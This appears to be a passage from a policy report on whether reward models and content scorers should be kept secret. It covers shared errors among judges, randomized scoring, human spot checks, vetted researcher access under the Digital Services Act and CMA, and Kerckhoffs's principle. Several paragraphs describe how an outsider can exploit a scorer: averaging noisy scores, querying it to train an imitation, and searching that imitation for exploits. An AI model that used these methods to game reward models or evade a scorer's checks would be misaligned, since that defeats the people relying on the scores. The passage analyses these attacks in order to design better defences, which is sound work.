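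Shared errors are a serious concern for open reward models because many of the leading ones have closely related base models or training data. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their panel of judges from three developers rejected much of what the weak judge accepted. But the language model hadn't trained against the panel. A producer with copies of all three filters can search for pages that pass them all.

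Randomness can make a scorer harder to exploit by leaving outsiders unsure what will count. Support for this comes mainly from formal models, including the coin toss between reward schemes that Ederer and colleagues studied and the smoother ranking rules of Madmon and colleagues. The drawback is that the scorer will sometimes rank a worse text above a better one. Adding random noise to the scores that an API returns is a weak defense, because an outsider who submits the same text 100 times and averages the results removes about 90% of the noise. If the owner always returns the same noisy score for the same text, the outsider can instead average the scores of slightly reworded versions.

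Random checks by people may work better. Suppose an owner has reviewers read a random 1% of the pages that its filter accepts, and removes all of a producer's pages if one is found to be worthless. A producer with 1,000 worthless pages past the filter is almost certain to have at least one checked, while a producer with ten has about a 10% chance. Producing many pages normally helps against a random scorer, because good and bad luck average out, but here it makes detection more likely. However, the owner must be able to tell which pages belong to the same producer, who may spread them over hundreds of sites.

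### Access for vetted researchers

An owner can give researchers access to a scorer if they agree not to share or exploit it. Lambert asked leading AI companies for something like this in 2023, and researchers could have done many of the audits of open reward models this way.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act provides a legal model for partial disclosure. It lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study certain risks to society. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create serious security weaknesses, but it doesn't make the final decision alone. When access is voluntary, an owner can favor friendly researchers or end the arrangement.

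The British rule gives most of this role to the regulator, the CMA. Google must send it confidential compliance reports, twice in the first year and then annually if there are no problems. The CMA can also require information that publishers never see, but these powers don't guarantee an audit. When the CMA reported in January 2026 that it had found no direct evidence of unfair ranking decisions, it also noted that it had not audited Google's algorithms in detail.

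### Security by open design

One general engineering argument against relying on secrecy is Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing a design also lets many experts look for faults before anyone depends on it. By this reasoning, a scorer that works only while its rules are secret is a bad scorer, and its owner should publish it and fix the faults people find.

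The principle suits a cipher because the secret is small, random and separate from the design. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If the key leaks, its owner can immediately generate another, and the cipher is as strong as before.

A reward model has no equivalent of a cipher's key. Its owner could publish the architecture and training method and keep the weights secret, but the weights also contain the errors that people exploit. Replacing the weights means training another model, which may inherit many of the same errors from its base model. Outsiders also learn something about a reward model from every score they see, whereas normal use of a sound cipher reveals practically nothing about its key.

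Some scorers come close to the cryptographer's ideal of a system that stays secure when its design is public. They depend on something that is hard to fake, such as an account's rating history in Community Notes, or hard to give up, such as the malware link in a spam message. An owner can test for this before release by giving a team full access to the scorer and asking people to judge the highest-scoring texts the team produces. If those texts are good, publishing the scorer poses little risk.

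Keeping a scorer secret also fails against someone who can query it repeatedly, like the swindler who worked out a lender's algorithm from its approvals. If a scorer adds up 25 weighted features, an outsider who can vary them independently needs only 26 exact scores to calculate every weight. A reward model is far too complicated for that method, but an outsider can collect its scores for many texts, train an imitation on them and look for exploits in the imitation.

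Liu and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well such an imitation might work. Exploits carried over from small judges to the larger judge only when the small judges had been trained on its written reasoning as well as its verdicts. An owner who wants to keep a scorer secret may therefore reveal much more by explaining each score than by returning only the number, although honest writers would find the explanation most useful.
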